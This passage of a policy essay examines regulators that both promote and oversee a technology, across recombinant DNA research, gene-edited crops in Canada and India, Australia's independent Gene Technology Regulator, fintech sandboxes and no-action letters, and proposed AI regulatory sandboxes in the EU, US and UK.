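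These reforms addressed individual conflicts of interest, because lawyers and ethicists had no experiments of their own to speed up. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out a remaining conflict that was "institutional in nature". NIH saw its mission as promoting biomedical research, and in June 1980 its director said publicly that it must avoid the role of regulator. The office suggested that another agency, or another part of the department, might be a better overseer.

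Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers a rare comparison with a body that had no duty to promote the technology. In 1976 its city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a review board that included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The board started from NIH's text, so its agreement proves less than it otherwise would, but it was free to reject that text and found little to change.

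### Evidence or pressure

NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years. It lowered the containment required for experiments and reduced its own oversight of them (Johnson 1982; *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress; Office of Technology Assessment).

| Revision | Containment | Federal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower levels for most experiments, and the least risky exempt | NIH stops reviewing most experiments before they start |
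| January 1980 | Lower levels for many experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* K-12 | Many K-12 researchers need to tell only their local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower levels for additional organisms | NIH stops registering about 97% of permitted experiments |
| July 1981 | K-12 and a few other organisms exempt | None for the exempt work |

The evidence for lower containment was good, at least for K-12, the weakened laboratory strain that scientists used in about 80% of the experiments. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Fredrickson later admitted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first rules should have consulted specialists in infection, who better understood how unlikely an epidemic strain was. The promoter's committee had made the rules for K-12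 too strict because it lacked this expertise.

Researchers were also pressing for change. RAC had begun revising the guidelines in January 1977, five months before the workshop, and Fredrickson wrote that the science was expanding "impatiently" while the guidelines stood still. NIH did not propose a formal programme to assess the risks until April 1979, after the first major relaxation. The K-12 exemption of 1981 was a response to a letter from representatives of the local committees that had to apply the rules.

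The loss of federal oversight is harder to justify by what scientists had learned. Knowing that K-12 is harmless does not show whether a laboratory working with a riskier organism follows the rules. Until the revision of November 1980 abolished the requirement, universities had to file a form with NIH for the 15 to 20% of experiments that seemed most dangerous. NIH could use these forms to spot violations and inconsistent decisions by local committees. Federal review had been useful. RAC once turned down an application because one of its members knew that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve toxin, which the applicant had not mentioned.

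Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this neglect of checking. But NIH had only six people working full-time on the guidelines, and an agency with no duty to promote the technology might also have cut paperwork once most of the risks turned out to be small.

Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that the controversy in the United States and Britain ended through the influence of governments, companies, scientists and parts of the public, not because the technical questions had been resolved. Britain's advisory committee included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy for about two years, but the two converged after 1978. If Wright is right, the same pressures would probably have reached a separate American regulator, and NIH's promotion duty only made them harder for it to resist.

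RAC did resist weakening the rules in one important case. In April 1981 Baltimore, who had earlier called on NIH to write the guidelines, joined another biologist in proposing to make them a voluntary code with no penalties. The following February the committee voted 17 to 3 for a rival text that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. RAC's own authority later declined. In 1996 NIH proposed abolishing the committee, then proposed in *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) to keep a smaller version that would no longer approve individual gene therapy experiments.

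### Canada's gene-edited seeds

The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) decides whether companies may plant new kinds of crops. In 2001 a panel of the Royal Society of Canada, the national academy, reviewed food biotechnology for the government and warned about agencies that both promote the technology and regulate it. In a statement available as GMWatch's *Royal Society of Canada confirms GMO critics concerns* (2001), Greenpeace and two other campaign groups took this to mean that CFIA had a conflict of interest.

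The Government of Canada replied with an action plan that CFIA and Health Canada wrote with three other departments. One was the agriculture ministry, whose work includes helping farm businesses grow. Elizabeth May of the Sierra Club complained that the plan left the conflict of interest unresolved, according to GMWatch's *Royal Society panel sceptical about future safety and transparency of biotech research* (2001).

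The question came up again in 2022, when CFIA was drafting guidance on which gene-edited seeds it needed to assess. Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding DNA from another species. The broadcaster Radio-Canada found that the metadata of one draft listed Jennifer Hubert as its author. Hubert worked for CropLife Canada, which represents pesticide and seed companies.

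In the English text of the story published by CBAN, a network of groups critical of genetic engineering, CFIA said its own Plant Biosafety Office had written the first version and sent a copy to associations of seed developers for initial feedback. The agency said officials then made their next changes in one of the returned copies, so the file kept Hubert's name. Alberta Farmer Express' *CropLife not driving CFIA policy, agency says* adds that the revised document went out to stakeholders for further comment. Hubert denied being the author but acknowledged giving "suggestions and recommendations".

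The explanation is plausible, because metadata often names the last owner of a file rather than the person who wrote the text. But even on CFIA's account, the associations of seed developers commented early, and officials typed the next draft into a returned copy. Early comments have an advantage because a proposal already in the text stays there unless someone argues for removing it, and later readers may not know that it came from a company. Measuring CropLife's influence would require comparing CFIA's first version with the copy that Hubert returned and checking which edits survived.

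A regulator can have good reasons to ask companies for wording, since breeders know which distinctions a laboratory can detect. It can reduce the risk of bias by publishing its own first draft alongside every later suggestion, and by sending the draft to likely objectors on the same day as to the companies. NIH came closer to this when it published the transcript of its 1976 hearing and the letters it received. Company employees also sit on groups that draft AI guidelines, where the same precautions would apply.

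In late 2022 CFIA paused the update while it discussed how to inform the public about new varieties. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, which gave ministers answers for Parliament, said that CFIA "always authors its own guidance and policies". In January 2023 the agriculture ministry formed a transparency committee that included organic growers, CropLife and Seeds Canada.

The Government of Canada (2023) announced the final guidance that May. A new plant needs a CFIA assessment if it contains DNA from another species or could harm the environment. The National Farmers Union had objected in its *Commentary on CFIA proposal for regulating gene edited plants* that the proposal would let companies sell most gene-edited seeds without telling the regulator or farmers. The government responded with a public database of varieties. The database is not part of any regulatory scheme,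 according to Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada's *Chair’s Report to the Minister*, although CropLife and Seeds Canada have said that their members intend to use it. The wider consultation therefore gave organic farmers, who need to avoid gene-edited seed, more information but created no legal duty to provide it.

### India's mustard and rice

India's Department of Biotechnology exists to develop the industry and pays for much of the research. It also houses the committee that reviews laboratory work and early trials of genetically modified organisms. The Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee (GEAC), which decides whether these organisms can be released into the environment, belongs to the environment ministry, but an official from the Department of Biotechnology co-chairs it. For example, scientists at the University of Delhi developed the mustard hybrid DMH-11 with money from the department,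 which then had a part in both stages of its review.

Campaigners had been challenging the system in the Supreme Court since the 2000s, and the court appointed a technical expert committee. In 2013 five of its six members advised against open field trials until the government had fixed gaps in regulation, including conflicts of interest. The sixth, a former head of the national farm research council, dissented.

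GEAC approved the environmental release of DMH-11 in 2022. On 23 July 2024 two judges disagreed about whether the approval was lawful, as SpicyIP's *(GM) Mustard and More* (2024) explains. Justice Nagarathna quashed it, partly because GEAC had relied on foreign studies and no Indian ones, according to Bar and Bench. Justice Karol upheld it. The case went to the chief justice and the approval stayed on hold.

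The judges did agree that the government should draw up a national policy on genetically modified crops (SCC Online, *SC calls for national policy on genetically modified crops*, 2024). The Supreme Court of India (2024) told the government to check the credentials and past records of experts who take part in decisions. The court said these experts should declare any conflict of interest, and the government should offset it by including a wide range of interests, possibly under rules with statutory force. These measures resemble Califano's 1978 changes to RAC and have the same limit, since the Department of Biotechnology can still fund a crop and help to review it.

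The dispute over rice concerned a different organisation, the Indian Council of Agricultural Research (ICAR), the government's main farm research body. On 4 May 2025 the agriculture minister announced two gene-edited varieties that ICAR scientists had bred, and honoured the scientists at the event. ICAR's *Union Agriculture Minister Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Announces Two Genome-Edited Rice Varieties* also shows that ICAR's director general is the secretary of a government department. The Coalition for a GM-Free India called the release illegal (Counterview, 2025) and blamed a 2022 government notification that exempted simple gene edits from the usual biosafety approvals. After the notification, the Department of Biotechnology wrote the guidelines for plants that qualify for the exemption.

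The coalition later alleged "scientific frauds" in the trial data, according to The Wire. ICAR had run those trials itself, through a national programme that has tested rice since 1965. According to The Week's *ICAR rebuts bias charges in gene-edited rice trials defends evaluation process* (2025), ICAR replied that both varieties had performed better in the regions they were meant for. A long-running programme with a standard method offers some protection against bias. But ICAR had bred the rice, and its minister had already promised farmers a second green revolution, so a negative result would have been hard to announce. An outside team with the data from each site could settle most of the argument.

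The Wire's *ICAR tightens publication rules after dispute over genome edited rice data* describes draft guidelines that would limit how ICAR scientists share findings and discourage them from publishing in international journals unless they are fully confident of the results. Some caution is reasonable, but the scientists who know the trials best are also the most likely to notice mistakes in them.

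### Australia's separate regulator

Before 2001, Australia relied on an advisory committee and voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering. The *Gene Technology Act 2000* created a Gene Technology Regulator, a statutory official with guaranteed independence. Nobody, including a minister, can tell the Regulator whether to issue a particular licence. The Regulator has no duty to expand the industry, although the aims listed in the Office of the Gene Technology Regulator's *Regulation of the National Gene Technology Scheme* include an "efficient and effective system for the application of gene technologies".

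The Act also limits how the government can relax the rules. Ministers can classify a type of work as low-risk only after the Regulator is satisfied that it involves no intentional release into the environment, according to the explanatory statement to the Australian Government's *Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2001). The results of the five tests for the four countries are as follows.

| Test | NIH guidelines, 1976–82 | Canada's 2023 seed guidance | India's mustard and rice rules | Australia's Act |
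|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Yes, with a containment level for each type of experiment | Partly: foreign DNA is a clear criterion, environmental harm is not | Partly: mustard needed approval, but a judge faulted the evidence | Yes, with set categories of risk |
| Covers the risky cases | Publicly funded work; companies by choice | Excludes most gene-edited plants | Covers mustard, exempts simple gene edits | Public and private work, but exempts the simplest gene edits |
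| Independently checked | Partly, through outsiders on local committees | Weakly: breeders judge whether their plants qualify | Weakly: the promoters took part in review or testing | Yes, by the Regulator's inspectors |
| Backed by a penalty | Loss of funding; none for companies | Yes, for plants within the rules | Yes, for crops within the rules | Yes, including criminal penalties |
| Tightened after failure | Once, over an uncertified yeast | Only by a voluntary database | Not yet | No serious accident to judge by |

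NIH tightened its safety rules once, rewriting an ambiguous sentence after the National Science Foundation had relied on it to fund work with a yeast that NIH had not certified.

Australia does best in the table, but its separate regulator is not the only possible reason. Its parliament passed a law with criminal penalties a generation after NIH wrote conditions for grants, and a dual-role agency with the same law would also have met several of the tests. Gene editing allows a fairer comparison, because Australia, India and Canada decided how to treat it within a few years of one another. In 2019 Australia exempted edits in which a tool cuts the DNA and the plant repairs the cut unaided. In 2022 India also exempted small edits in which scientists supply a piece of DNA for the plant to copy. In 2023 Canada went further and exempted most edited plants without foreign DNA. Australia, with its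 separate regulator, was the most cautious, but three countries are far too few to rule out other explanations.

ICAR's two rice varieties are of the simplest type, so Australia would have exempted them too. A separate gene technology regulator would not have changed that part of the Indian dispute. It also would not have answered the allegations about yields, because Australia's Regulator assesses risks to health and the environment, not yields.

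### Expertise and the harms that did not happen

Defenders of NIH's role can cite a strong record. Talbot wrote in 1983 that scientists in thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over ten years without demonstrating any hazard. According to the National Library of Medicine's history, three decades of research produced no new epidemic disease by accident. The guidelines also held back the people NIH was supposed to help. Two European groups gained about a year's head start while NIH prohibited cloning of the hepatitis B virus, a ban that a promoter concerned only with growth would have lifted sooner.

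NIH's clean record is weaker evidence that its oversight was good than that the technology was safe. If the technique was nearly harmless, even a poor regulator would have avoided disaster. A clean record also can't rule out rare accidents. By a statistical rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the true accident rate is probably below 3/n. A million clones without an accident would therefore suggest a rate below three in a million. If laboratories then made a million clones a year, that rate would still allow up to three accidents annually, which would be unacceptable if each could start an epidemic. The clones were also not a random sample, because the rules had banned or contained the experiments that seemed most dangerous. The Falmouth experts' biological reasons for thinking K-12 harmless are more reassuring than the number of clones made without an accident.

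Promoters do hold some of the expertise that safety rules require. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) needed molecular biologists, and one specialist's knowledge stopped the nerve toxin experiment. But a funder attracts experts in the work it funds, and RAC had to look elsewhere for knowledge of infection, occupational health and industrial fermentation. A regulator can also take advice from scientists without letting their funder sign the rules. Australia's Gene Technology Regulator consults a technical committee of scientists but makes the licensing decision alone.

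## Exemptions granted by regulators with a growth duty: fintech sandboxes

Canada and India each exempted a whole class of gene-edited plants from review, whereas financial regulators often relax the rules for one company at a time, in a regulatory sandbox. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks, lenders and investment firms treat their customers, opened the first sandbox in 2016, and more than fifty countries have since set up their own. Outsiders find these exemptions harder to judge than a published rule because the FCA keeps each firm's proposal confidential and settles the terms with the firm.

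### How the FCA admits and tests a firm

The Treasury asked the FCA to study the idea, and the FCA replied with a plan, *Regulatory sandbox* (2015). The FCA argued for a sandbox mainly on the grounds of competition and customer choice, but it also wanted the UK to remain "Europe's leading FinTech Hub". It was therefore already pursuing growth eight years before Parliament made that a duty.

The current procedure, from the FCA's guides *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* and *Regulatory Sandbox*, leaves officials a choice at every step.

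| Step | What happens | What the FCA decides |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The firm describes its product and testing plan | Whether to close the case within two to three weeks, with no detailed feedback and no appeal |
| Full assessment | A panel of senior officials considers the case for 8 to 12 weeks | Whether the product is innovative enough and good for consumers |
| Preparation | The firm and a case officer plan the test for about four weeks | Which rules to interpret, modify or waive |
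| Test | The firm serves a small number of customers for about six months | The size of the test and the safeguards |
| Exit | The firm reports its results within three months | Whether to lift the restrictions on its licence |

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* require a product to be within the FCA's remit, genuinely innovative, beneficial to consumers, ready to test and in need of the sandbox. Officials check each criterion against a list of positive and negative signs. Some signs are fairly concrete, such as whether desk research turns up similar products, but the signs of consumer benefit are looser. They include lower prices and better security, but also making it easier for firms to enter the market or comply with FCA rules, which benefits firms and may not benefit their customers. Possible harm to consumers counts against an application, but the criteria set no level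 of harm at which the panel must refuse it.

The FCA rejects most applicants to its sandbox. It had accepted 172 of 629 (27%) by the end of 2023, according to its *10 Year Anniversary* report. The FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) shows that it accepted 4 of 43 in the year to March 2024, 16 of 52 the next year and 14 of 142 the year after. These low rates are weak evidence of strict screening for danger, because the most common reasons for refusal concern the best use of the FCA's time. According to *Theme 4*, the FCA's page of performance data, the firm did not need the support in 59% of refusals, and the product was not innovative enough in 58%.

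A firm admitted to the sandbox still needs a licence. The FCA's most used tool in the early years was restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the agreed test and has requirements in proportion to it. The FCA can also give an informal steer, which the firm follows at its own risk, or individual guidance on how it would interpret a rule in the firm's case. Only a waiver sets a rule aside. By law, the FCA must first be satisfied that the rule would be unduly burdensome for the firm or would not achieve its purpose, and that waiving it would not harm any of the FCA's objectives. The FCA cannot waive Acts of Parliament. Where it can issue neither individual guidance nor a waiver, it can write a letter promising no disciplinary action over the test.

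### Who carries the risk during a test

The 2015 plan considered four ways to protect customers. Firms could test only on people who had given informed consent, as in a clinical trial. They could give customers the same rights as customers of other financial firms, or prove that they had enough capital to compensate every loss. The FCA preferred the fourth option, agreeing suitable protection with each firm. It admitted that customers might suffer if the agreed protection was insufficient.

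The FCA later limited its own discretion. Under its *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, retail customers "should not bear the risks of sandbox testing". They can always complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and they can claim from the national compensation scheme if the firm fails. Only sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims. The rule is specific, provides independent redress, and does well on the five tests of rigour.

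One weakness is that firms do not have to tell retail customers by default that they are taking part in a test, though the FCA may require this as an additional safeguard. Another is that waivers can reduce redress, because a firm that ignores a waived rule has not broken it. According to the FCA's own 2015 analysis, the compensation scheme would then pay only if the firm had breached general law, for example by negligence, and the ombudsman might assess the complaint differently.

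The FCA often required more than the default safeguards. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes extra capital requirements, simulated hacking of firms' systems, and human advisers who reviewed computer-generated investment advice. Firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money was lost. One such firm sent pounds to South Africa in under an hour, at rates 5% to 50% better than the best alternative, so some customers gained from the test.

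### Growth as a legal duty

Section 25 of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* gave the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) a new duty to promote, "so far as reasonably possible", the international competitiveness of the UK economy, particularly its financial sector, and the economy's medium- to long-term growth. This objective is secondary, so the FCA pursues it only while advancing its main objectives, which include consumer protection.

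The FCA's *Our secondary objective* explains that the duty applies when it makes rules, general guidance and general policy, but not when it licenses, supervises or punishes a particular firm. On paper, the officials who license a sandbox firm should give growth no weight. But the duty does apply to the policy they work under, and the FCA's measures of progress on growth include the number of sandbox applications, which rose by 173% in 2025/26. This choice of measure is consistent with the multitask model, because application numbers are easy to publish but nobody can count the customers whom a refusal protected.

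The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has a stronger growth duty. Its founding Act lists growing Singapore "as an internationally competitive financial centre" among its principal objects, alongside price stability and financial stability. MAS also opened a sandbox in 2016. Its guidelines name requirements that it may relax during a test, such as minimum capital and track record, and others that it will not, including the confidentiality of customers' information, the handling of their money and checks against money laundering. The regulator with the stronger growth duty therefore published the clearer list of which requirements could be relaxed. Two regulators are too few to support a general rule, but the comparison counts against the idea that a stronger growth duty leads to vaguer safeguards.

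It is also unclear how much the UK duty has changed regulators' behaviour. In 2025 a House of Lords committee that studied the growth objectives of the FCA and the UK's bank regulator concluded that a "deeply entrenched culture of risk aversion" was holding them back, according to the law firm Linklaters (2025). However, City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance* reports that the FCA approved 13 cryptocurrency firms' registrations in the year to April 2026, more than twice as many as in 2024, while rejections fell from nine to one. The growth duty does not apply to individual decisions such as registrations, so if it contributed to this change, the duty or the political pressure behind it was influencing decisions outside its legal scope. But applications also fell, from 27 to 22, and City AM suggests that earlier rejections may have deterred some firms. If the weakest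 candidates stayed away, approvals could rise with no change in standards.

### What the funding study measured

The best evidence on sandboxes concerns funding. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) compares firms that had entered the FCA's sandbox with firms that had not, over the same period. This was possible because the FCA originally admitted firms in successive groups, six months apart. Anything that raised investment in all fintech companies, such as low interest rates, would affect both groups and so would not explain a difference between them.

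Firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, so a 10% chance, for example, would become 15%. Entrants were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, a summary by the same economists, suggests this is probably because investors struggle to judge a new product when they don't know how regulators will treat it, and a sandbox removes some of that doubt.

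Selection may explain part of the effect. The FCA looks for a well-developed plan and enough resources to carry out a test, and it decides when a firm is ready. A company about to win investment anyway is more likely to meet those conditions, and staggered entry can't fully remove that problem. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) takes a different approach and reports signs that the benefits spread to companies outside the sandbox. If so, Cornelli and colleagues' comparison may understate the total effect, because some of their baseline firms also gained.

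Neither study shows whether sandboxes are safe. Cornelli and colleagues measured capital, survival and patents, but not customers' losses or complaints, or whether the FCA wrote better rules because of what it learned. By these measures, a fintech lender that treated its borrowers badly but attracted a large investment would count as a success.

The FCA's 2017 review has a similar gap, because its indicators of success did not include complaints or losses. The indicators were that 75% of the first group completed their tests, about 90% of those were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment. On consumer protection, the review reported that every test had followed the standard safeguards and that one firm had used its exit plan after too few customers signed up.

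No study appears to fill this gap. A good one would follow firms for several years after they left the sandbox and compare ombudsman complaints against them with those against similar firms that the FCA licensed in the ordinary way. Researchers would probably need the ombudsman's help, because it publishes figures only for firms with more than a minimum number of cases, which many start-ups never reach.

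### Riskwashing, and the case for closer supervision

More investment after entry could mean that investors had learned something true about the firm, or that they read too much into the FCA's involvement. Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska (2022), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, call the second possibility riskwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that a sandbox makes risky products look legitimate because a public authority has visibly examined them. The funding study can't distinguish between the two explanations, since both predict more investment.

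The FCA evidently knows about the problem, since it warns applicants against "seeking endorsement rather than regulatory engagement". But a firm that claims no endorsement can still gain a reputation for safety by finishing a test without incident. Suppose a lending product would seriously harm one customer in 1,000. A test on 300 customers would have about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of including no such case, and the firm could then truthfully tell investors that nobody had been seriously harmed. Small tests limit the damage while they last, but they are poor at detecting rare harms before a wider launch.

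Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, warns more broadly in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019) that relaxed rules trade away some consumer protection and financial stability for innovation, and that countries competing for the same fintech companies may relax their rules too far. A regulator that selects firms and helps them launch may also come to see their success as its own. The hub argument in the FCA's 2015 plan shows that the FCA was considering competition between countries from the start.

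Defenders reply that sandbox firms receive more supervision than other new entrants, and that the regulator learns about a technology before it is widespread. The FCA's case officers learned from tests of digital currencies for sending money abroad that price swings, transaction fees and the availability of exchanges caused problems. The FCA could use these findings when licensing later firms.

Whether a sandbox protects customers depends largely on what the firm would have done without it. If the firm would have obtained an ordinary licence and launched anyway, the sandbox adds a case officer and a limit on customers. If the firm would never have launched, the sandbox exposes customers to a product they would not otherwise have encountered, although some of those products will be good. The FCA's criteria favour the second kind of firm, since one sign that a firm needs support is that full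 authorisation would be too costly or difficult for a short test. Defenders of the sandbox therefore can't assume that its extra supervision makes customers safer overall.

### Malta's crypto licence

Regulators can also be lenient when they grant ordinary licences. Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), a company licensed in one member state can serve customers in all of them. The state that grants the licence gains jobs and fees, while most of the customers may live elsewhere. Each national regulator therefore has some reason to approve applications quickly and on easy terms.

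Malta, a small state, has courted the crypto industry since passing its own crypto law in 2018. In April 2025 the board of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, decided to review how the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) had licensed one crypto company, according to Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations ESMA recommendations in peer review report*. ESMA did not name the company.

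BusinessNow.mt, a Maltese business news site, reported that the MFSA fully met expectations for its resources and supervisory set-up, largely met them for its supervision and use of powers, and only partially met them for the authorisation itself. Several "material issues" were still unresolved when it granted the licence. A wish to be early fits these ratings better than a lack of staff, which regulators often blame for weak checks, because the MFSA's resources fully met expectations.

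The evidence is still limited. ESMA examined a single licence and did not review any other country's regulator in the same way, so nobody knows whether France or Germany would have scored higher. The heads of national regulators sit on ESMA's board, and some of their countries compete with Malta for the same companies. ESMA also addressed its recommendations to every national regulator licensing crypto firms (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESMA peer review of CASP authorisation and supervision in Malta*, 2025), which suggests that it did not think the problem was confined to Malta.

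Malta also has a separate body, FinanceMalta, to advertise its financial sector, so this is not a clear case of one organisation with two legal duties. Yet the MFSA (2025) welcomed the review as support for Malta's position as a "leading jurisdiction" for regulating digital assets. A supervisor with no interest in promotion would have had little reason to mention the country's position, which suggests that a regulator can care about attracting companies even when promotion is formally another body's job.

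### No-action letters in the United States

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US consumer finance law, is a useful comparison because its legal duties stayed the same while its exemption policy changed repeatedly. One of its statutory aims is for markets to "facilitate access and innovation", but it has no duty to make American finance more competitive.

The CFPB's main tool was the no-action letter, which tells a named company that the agency will not act against it on a specified matter. The CFPB gave one in September 2017 to Upstart, whose AI model helps banks decide whom to lend to and at what price, and another in November 2020. Banks made 1.3 million loans through Upstart in 2021, worth $11.8 billion, according to the CFPB's announcement of the letter's end. The FCA caps the size of its sandbox tests, so the CFPB, which has no growth duty, had given a far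 larger exemption than the FCA's sandbox would allow.

The 2020 letter required Upstart to tell the CFPB before making significant changes to the model. On 13 April 2022 the company announced that it wanted to add many new variables. The CFPB needed time to study them, and Upstart preferred to give up the letter. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) quotes the order, in which the CFPB said that keeping the letter would have required "more rigorous monitoring". The CFPB agreed with Upstart that such a review would prevent quick business decisions about the model.

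Exempting an AI system that changes often is difficult because the regulator assesses one version and the company soon wants to sell another. If the regulator reviews each change, the company loses more time than the exemption saves. If it doesn't, the exemption ends up covering a model that nobody has checked.

By then the CFPB had turned against the programme. In May 2022 it replaced its Office of Innovation and called its no-action letters and its own sandbox ineffective. A review that year found that the policies had failed to achieve their stated aim (CFPB, 2025). In January 2025 the CFPB issued new policies with added safeguards, one for no-action letters and one for sandbox approvals (*Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals*, 2025). On 12 May 2025, under a new administration, acting director Russell Vought withdrew both (Morgan Lewis, *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded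 & Remaining*), along with 65 other guidance documents. He wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" (PYMNTS, *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*).

The statute did not change, so changes in who was in charge most likely caused these reversals. The last one seems odd at first, because an administration that favoured lighter regulation abolished a route to it. That route may have mattered less by then, since a company gains little from an agency's promise not to act against it if it already expects no action.

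### Sandboxes for AI

Governments are now extending sandboxes from finance to AI. In a financial sandbox, a regulator relaxes its own rules. The newer American and British proposals would shift some of that power towards people whose main job is not to enforce those rules.

| Scheme | Who grants the exemption | Promotion duty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK financial sandbox | FCA | Secondary, and not for individual licences | Open |
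| Singapore's financial sandbox | MAS | One of its principal objects | Open |
| US no-action letters | CFPB | Only a general aim of access and innovation | Policy withdrawn in May 2025 |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | National AI authorities; the EU's AI Office for its own | The Act's aims for sandboxes include innovation and competitiveness | National deadline is 2 August 2027 |
| US SANDBOX Act | White House science office, with federal agencies | Part of the president's staff, which promotes AI | Bill, not passed |
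| UK AI Growth Lab | Undecided between ministers and regulators | The sponsoring department promotes AI | Advisory only; exemptions need a new law |

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier AI systems, requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox. A participating developer that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, though it must still pay for any damage it causes. When the test ends, the authority writes a report, which officials must take "positively into account" when they later check whether the system complies with the Act. Giving the test this official weight is useful if it was thorough, but otherwise comes close to what Brown and Piroska feared.

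Few of these sandboxes exist. In August 2025 only Spain had one in operation and sixteen countries had announced no plans, according to European Parliament research cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Spain's had taken 12 high-risk systems. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved it back by a year (Council announcement, in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The law also lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general AI models, open a sandbox for the whole EU, with priority for smaller companies (CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). The delay is a reminder that a sandbox needs expert staff. Most countries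 did not open a token one in time, as they could have if they had merely wanted to look friendly to AI companies.

The American bill, the SANDBOX Act, goes further. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, introduced it in September 2025 to free developers from "outdated or inflexible federal rules" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*). Companies would ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to waive or modify federal rules for their AI products. A waiver would last up to two years, and a company could renew it for up to ten years in total (Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*).

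An advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* objects that a waiver under the bill would take effect automatically if the agency that wrote the rule did not act within 90 days, and that the director of OSTP could overrule the agency's refusal. The FCA, by contrast, can waive a rule only if it is satisfied that its objectives will not suffer, so the rule stays in force if it does not act. Under the bill, an understaffed agency would grant waivers by default, and complicated applications would be the most likely to miss the deadline.

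The bill includes some safeguards that the FCA's sandbox lacks. Participants would have to disclose publicly that they were in the sandbox, while the FCA leaves disclosure to retail customers optional. They would also have to report any harm within 72 hours, and could still face civil lawsuits and unrelated criminal charges. Cruz says a sandbox is "not a free pass". The Center for American Progress objects to the bill's breadth in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation*. Almost any federal rule might apply to some AI product, so the waiver power could in principle extend to medicines, cars or bank loans.

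OSTP has policy staff but no inspectors. Its director, Michael Kratsios, argued for sandboxes as the only witness at a Senate hearing on the day Cruz unveiled the bill. If OSTP overruled an agency and the product then hurt someone, the agency would have to deal with the consequences of a decision it had opposed. Legisletter's *S. 2750* lists the bill's referral to Cruz's committee on 10 September 2025 as its latest action.

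*AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, proposed a similar sandbox for the whole economy. It would make "targeted regulatory modifications" for AI products that existing rules hold back. The department left open whether the government would run the lab centrally or a lead regulator would run each test. The choice matters because a regulator that relaxes its own rule has to supervise the product afterwards and answer for what goes wrong, whereas a minister could claim credit for the new business and leave the regulator to handle the complaints.

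An advisory version of the lab began on 9 June 2026 with a pilot in legal services, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). It can explain the rules to companies but cannot change them, so a company in the pilot must obey the same rules as a law firm outside it until Parliament grants that power. A minister had told the House of Lords in March that legislation would follow (Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*), and Tech Jacks Solutions gave autumn 2026 as an unconfirmed target.

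## How a promotion duty shapes the wording of AI guidelines

Regulatory sandboxes can only relax existing rules, and few rules dealt with AI specifically when governments began writing guidance for it in the late 2010s. Anyone who wanted gentle treatment for the technology therefore had to influence the wording of the guidance itself. A company would have to stop selling a citizen-scoring system if the guidance said "Nobody may sell a system that scores citizens", but would only have to add a paragraph to its documentation if it said "scoring citizens raises concerns".

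### The European expert group

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 as part of a strategy with three aims. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) lists these as boosting investment, preparing for social and economic change, and ensuring an adequate ethical and legal framework. The Commission asked the group's 52 members both to write ethics guidelines and to advise on policy and investment. This made the group a dual-role body, although it was temporary and could not issue binding rules.

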